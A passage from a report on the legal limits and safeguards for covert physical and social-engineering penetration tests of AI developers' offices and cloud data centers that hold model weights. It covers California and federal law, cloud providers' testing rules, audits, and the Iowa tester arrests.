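An employer's permission isn't always enough when a law protects its employees. California's Civil Code section 1798.79 makes it a crime to read a person's identification card by radio "without that person's knowledge and prior consent," punishable by up to a year in jail, a $1,500 fine or both. The definitions in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* expressly include identification cards for employees and contractors. They cover only documents that a single person uses, so the law probably doesn't cover a visitor badge that the front desk gives to a different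 person each day.

A tester who secretly reads an employee's badge on a train would seem to commit the offense. But the text on FindLaw has an exception for "an act of good faith security research, experimentation, or scientific inquiry," including work that helps find security flaws. A test the employer ordered in writing probably qualifies. The section doesn't define good faith or mention commercial testing, so the contract should state what flaw the testers are looking for and when they will delete the card data.

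The same section punishes anyone who knowingly discloses the secret keys of such a card system. The research exception applies to this offense too, but it refers to a person's card and information derived from it, so it less clearly covers a key taken from a door reader. That is a reason for testers to leave such keys out of their report, as Meriac did with HID's.

Public.Law's *Penal Code section 632* forbids recording a confidential conversation, in person or by telephone, without the consent of all parties. The penalties include fines of up to $2,500 per violation. If each call counted as one violation, recording 48 calls without consent, the number of calls in the Twente telephone experiment, could bring fines of up to $120,000.

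Section 632.7 also applies to calls involving cellular or cordless phones. Akin Gump's *California Supreme Court Increases Privacy Protections for Covered Cellular Communications* describes a 2021 ruling that this section covers both the people on the call and eavesdroppers. A tester therefore can't avoid the law by arguing that callers may record their own conversations.

The simplest solution is to take notes instead of recording the call. A tester posing as IT support could also announce at the start that the call is being recorded. Many real support lines do this, so the test would lose little realism. A lawyer would still have to consider whether an employee's consent counts when the caller has lied about who they are.

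Section 632 also affects tests of eavesdropping, one of the ways Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say research insights can leak. Pointing a sensitive microphone at a meeting room would require the consent of everyone talking inside, who would then know about the test. The developer could instead have two people who know about the test read from a script in the room while testers outside try to record them. This would show how well sound travels through the window, but not whether researchers discuss secrets where outsiders can overhear them. RCFP, a press-freedom group, says the law doesn't apply to conversations in public places. That exception might cover a conversation on the sidewalk but probably not one on a research floor.

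### Computers and false officials

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by deliberately accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding one's authorized access. The developer can authorize testers to attack its own laptops and servers, but not the landlord's door controllers or an employee's personal phone.

In May 2022, the Department of Justice announced that federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, which it defined as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The announcement is now in the department's archive and may be outdated, so a tester would need to check the current policy. The policy doesn't affect civil lawsuits, according to an analysis on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles. It also wouldn't have helped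 the testers in Iowa, who faced state charges for entering a building.

Some pretexts are illegal no matter who authorizes the test. Under *18 U.S.C. § 912*, as published by FindLaw, it is a federal crime to pretend to be "an officer or employee acting under the authority of the United States" and then act in that role. It is also a crime to use the false role to demand or obtain a document or anything else of value. The maximum prison sentence is three years, and the section has no exception for security tests. A landlord or developer can allow a tester into its hallway, but cannot authorize the tester to pose as an FBI agent or workplace safety inspector. California has separate laws against impersonating police officers and firefighters.

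A real spy might use any of these roles. To find out whether front-desk guards would check an inspector's identity, the developer could hold an announced exercise, ask them what they would do, and see whether they can find the agency's real telephone number.

### Testing a cloud provider's staff and buildings

Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers test their own cloud systems, but this permission doesn't cover the provider's staff or data centers. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting*, a page from Amazon's cloud business, lists "physical attacks against Amazon or AWS employees, offices, and data centers" among the activities outside its program for reporting flaws. The list also includes "social engineering of Amazon or AWS employees, contractors, vendors, or service providers." Anyone who does either is permanently disqualified from the program.

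Those rules are for researchers who report flaws. In separate guidance for customers, AWS lets them run penetration tests on their own resources without approval but bars them from assessing AWS infrastructure outside their account. For a red-team exercise or simulated phishing, AWS asks the customer to submit a form describing the plan and its risks.

Microsoft applies the same rules to customers, outside researchers and the testing companies they hire. It bans "phishing or social engineering attacks targeting Microsoft employees." It also bans access to property without the owner's explicit written consent, which is broad enough to cover a data center, although the rules don't mention entering buildings. Testers who find a flaw must stop once they have demonstrated it and may not move on to other machines. RAND's SL4 exercise, in which a team starts from the servers holding the weights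 and tries to get information out, might therefore need Microsoft's special agreement if it involved Microsoft's own infrastructure.

Google's *Cloud Security FAQ* says customers don't have to notify Google before a penetration test, but must ensure that it affects only their own projects. Google also forbids customers from using its cloud services to gain unauthorized access to the equipment behind them, or from looking for vulnerabilities in the services unless their contract allows it. Neither the FAQ nor these restrictions expressly mention deceiving Google's staff or entering its buildings. This omission doesn't give customers permission, because trespass law applies even if a cloud contract doesn't mention it.

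These rules can also affect a phishing test on the developer's own staff. Google bans using its cloud services for phishing, and Microsoft bans using its own for phishing "against others." Testers who plan to send mock phishing messages from a rented cloud account should ask the provider first, because it may otherwise suspend the account during the test.

A large AI developer could try to negotiate better terms than the standard ones. The provider might refuse to let a customer's testers into a building that also holds other companies' data, but agree to have its own testers try to get in while a representative of the developer watches. The two companies would have to decide in advance who sees the results and whether the test covers technicians with valid badges, the group at the center of the dispute over Anthropic's security promises.

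### What a provider's audits can replace

Without such an agreement, the developer has to rely on the provider's own tests and on reports by outside auditors. Microsoft's security guidance advises customers to use Microsoft's own red-teaming for the infrastructure it manages. *O365 Tidbit* (Weaver, 2018), a post on a Microsoft blog, points customers to a long list of audit reports on Microsoft's cloud services.

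Two common kinds are SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an accountant examines whether the controls the provider describes worked over a period, often six months to a year. For a building, the accountant usually checks samples of records, watches procedures and interviews staff. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that an auditor found that the company's system for managing security risks meets the standard. Neither requires the auditor to try to sneak in.

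Suppose an auditor takes 40 names from a data center's visitor log and finds an approved request for every one. This is decent evidence that the front desk follows the procedure with people who sign in. An intruder who came through the loading dock wouldn't be in the log, so a larger sample wouldn't reveal them.

Reports of penetration tests can also be easy to misread as covering physical entry. In a document for customers that follow the UK's telecoms security rules, Google says that outside specialists test its production network at least once a year. That statement refers to the network, not to physical entry to the buildings that house it. Google also lets customers conduct security audits on terms set out in its data processing contract, and they might be able to use an audit to ask about physical entry.

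The developer's most useful question would be whether testers have tried to enter the site that holds its weights without warning the guards. If so, it should ask how many times they tried, how far they got and what the provider changed afterward. A provider with dozens of data centers could pass an audit that covers only some of them and still have a weak guard post at the site that holds the weights.

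The standards behind these reports are general. IAPS found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centers, and that responsibility for some defenses was spread across several vendors and providers. It recommended that governments develop a standard, partly so that companies could show customers and insurers how secure they are. If that standard included covert entry tests, a developer could compare providers without negotiating a test with each one.

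### Whether legal risk makes the tests rare

Break-in tests don't seem to be rare in general. MSSP Alert, a trade publication, reported that after the Iowa arrests, Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, called such tests "very common" and said his company did "hundreds of these a year." Kennedy (2019), in *A Message of Support*, wrote that organizations around the world conducted them regularly. His company, TrustedSec, had staff dedicated to them.

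Both men sell these tests and were defending the arrested testers, so they had reasons to make the work sound routine. McAndrew's "hundreds" may include mild daytime visits as well as midnight entries. Still, ISACA's guide and the NIST control for facility penetration tests suggest that the trade is established, since neither would be much use if hardly anyone did the work.

If Coalfire did 200 tests in 2019 and only the Iowa case led to charges, 0.5 percent of its tests that year led to charges. This very rough estimate may be too high for the industry, since Coalfire was chosen for the calculation only because its testers were arrested, or too low if other arrests never became public.

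An arrest can still be costly for the people involved. Coalfire paid the legal costs of getting its employees out of jail, and Kennedy called the case "extremely concerning" for consultants doing similar work. Before a test, a small testing company should find out whether its insurance would pay to defend an employee against a criminal charge. Its contract should also state whether the client will pay if it turns out that the client had no right to authorize the entry.

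Counts of tests from several companies before and after the September 2019 arrests would best show whether the arrests discouraged testing. The clearest change so far is the Iowa Supreme Court's ban on night entries, which restricted one client's tests but didn't end them. Cloud providers' rules similarly keep customers' testers out of particular buildings without discouraging tests elsewhere.

Outsiders can't tell from the lack of public reports whether AI developers test their offices regularly or not at all. If five large developers each had four offices and tested every office once a year, they would run 20 tests a year, at most a tenth of the number Coalfire alone said it did. At a rate of one arrest per 200 tests, they could expect about one arrest in ten years. Without an arrest, a client has little reason to publish anything, and its contract may forbid the testers to talk.

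### Protecting testers without losing the surprise

The easiest safeguard to arrange is a contact who will answer the phone at any hour of the test. There should be at least two, in case one is asleep or on a plane, and guards should be able to find their numbers in a company directory. The contacts have to know when the testers will arrive, but this makes the test hardly less realistic as long as the contacts don't work at the front desk.

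Kennedy advises testers to verify the scope and authorization of a test, and warns of legal trouble if they break into the wrong building. For the San Francisco office, this means a lawyer reads the lease, and both the developer and the landlord sign a letter giving the address, floors, dates, hours and permitted methods. The drawback is that more people know about the test, and a building manager who has signed the letter may be tempted to tell the guards to stay alert that week.

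Testers also have to decide when to show their authorization letter. If they show it as soon as a receptionist asks a question, they won't learn how the receptionist would have handled the pretext, but if they keep lying to an armed guard, somebody could get hurt. The rules of engagement could let them maintain the pretext with unarmed staff but require them to drop it at once for police or anyone with a weapon.

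Advance notice to the police reduces the greatest danger, which is that officers responding to an alarm will kill a tester. Sheriff Chad Leonard told Iowa lawmakers that the courthouse test could have ended with "five deputies potentially killing two people." The developer could give a senior officer the testers' names and photographs and ask that the dispatcher know how to reach the contacts. The guards can remain unaware of the test so that their reactions stay realistic. Notice does make the police response unrealistic, because officers who know that an alarm may be a test will probably drive more slowly and be less cautious when they arrive.

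Giving the police a two-week window instead of an exact night would preserve some surprise, but an officer may forget a ten-day-old notice. If the developer mainly wants to know how quickly police arrive, it can arrange an alarm drill with them without sending testers into the building.

The last safeguard is a stop signal, a phrase used to tell everyone to end the test. The testers raise their hands, drop the pretext and say the phrase, and a guard supervisor confirms it by telephone. The guard should hold the person until the supervisor has confirmed it, since a real intruder could have learned the phrase. Changing the phrase for each test makes this less likely.

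Teaching guards about the signal also tells them that some intruders are testers. They may watch more carefully as a result, though the effect may not last. But a guard who has met several testers and no real intruders might assume that the next stranger is also a tester and let them leave before the supervisor answers the phone.
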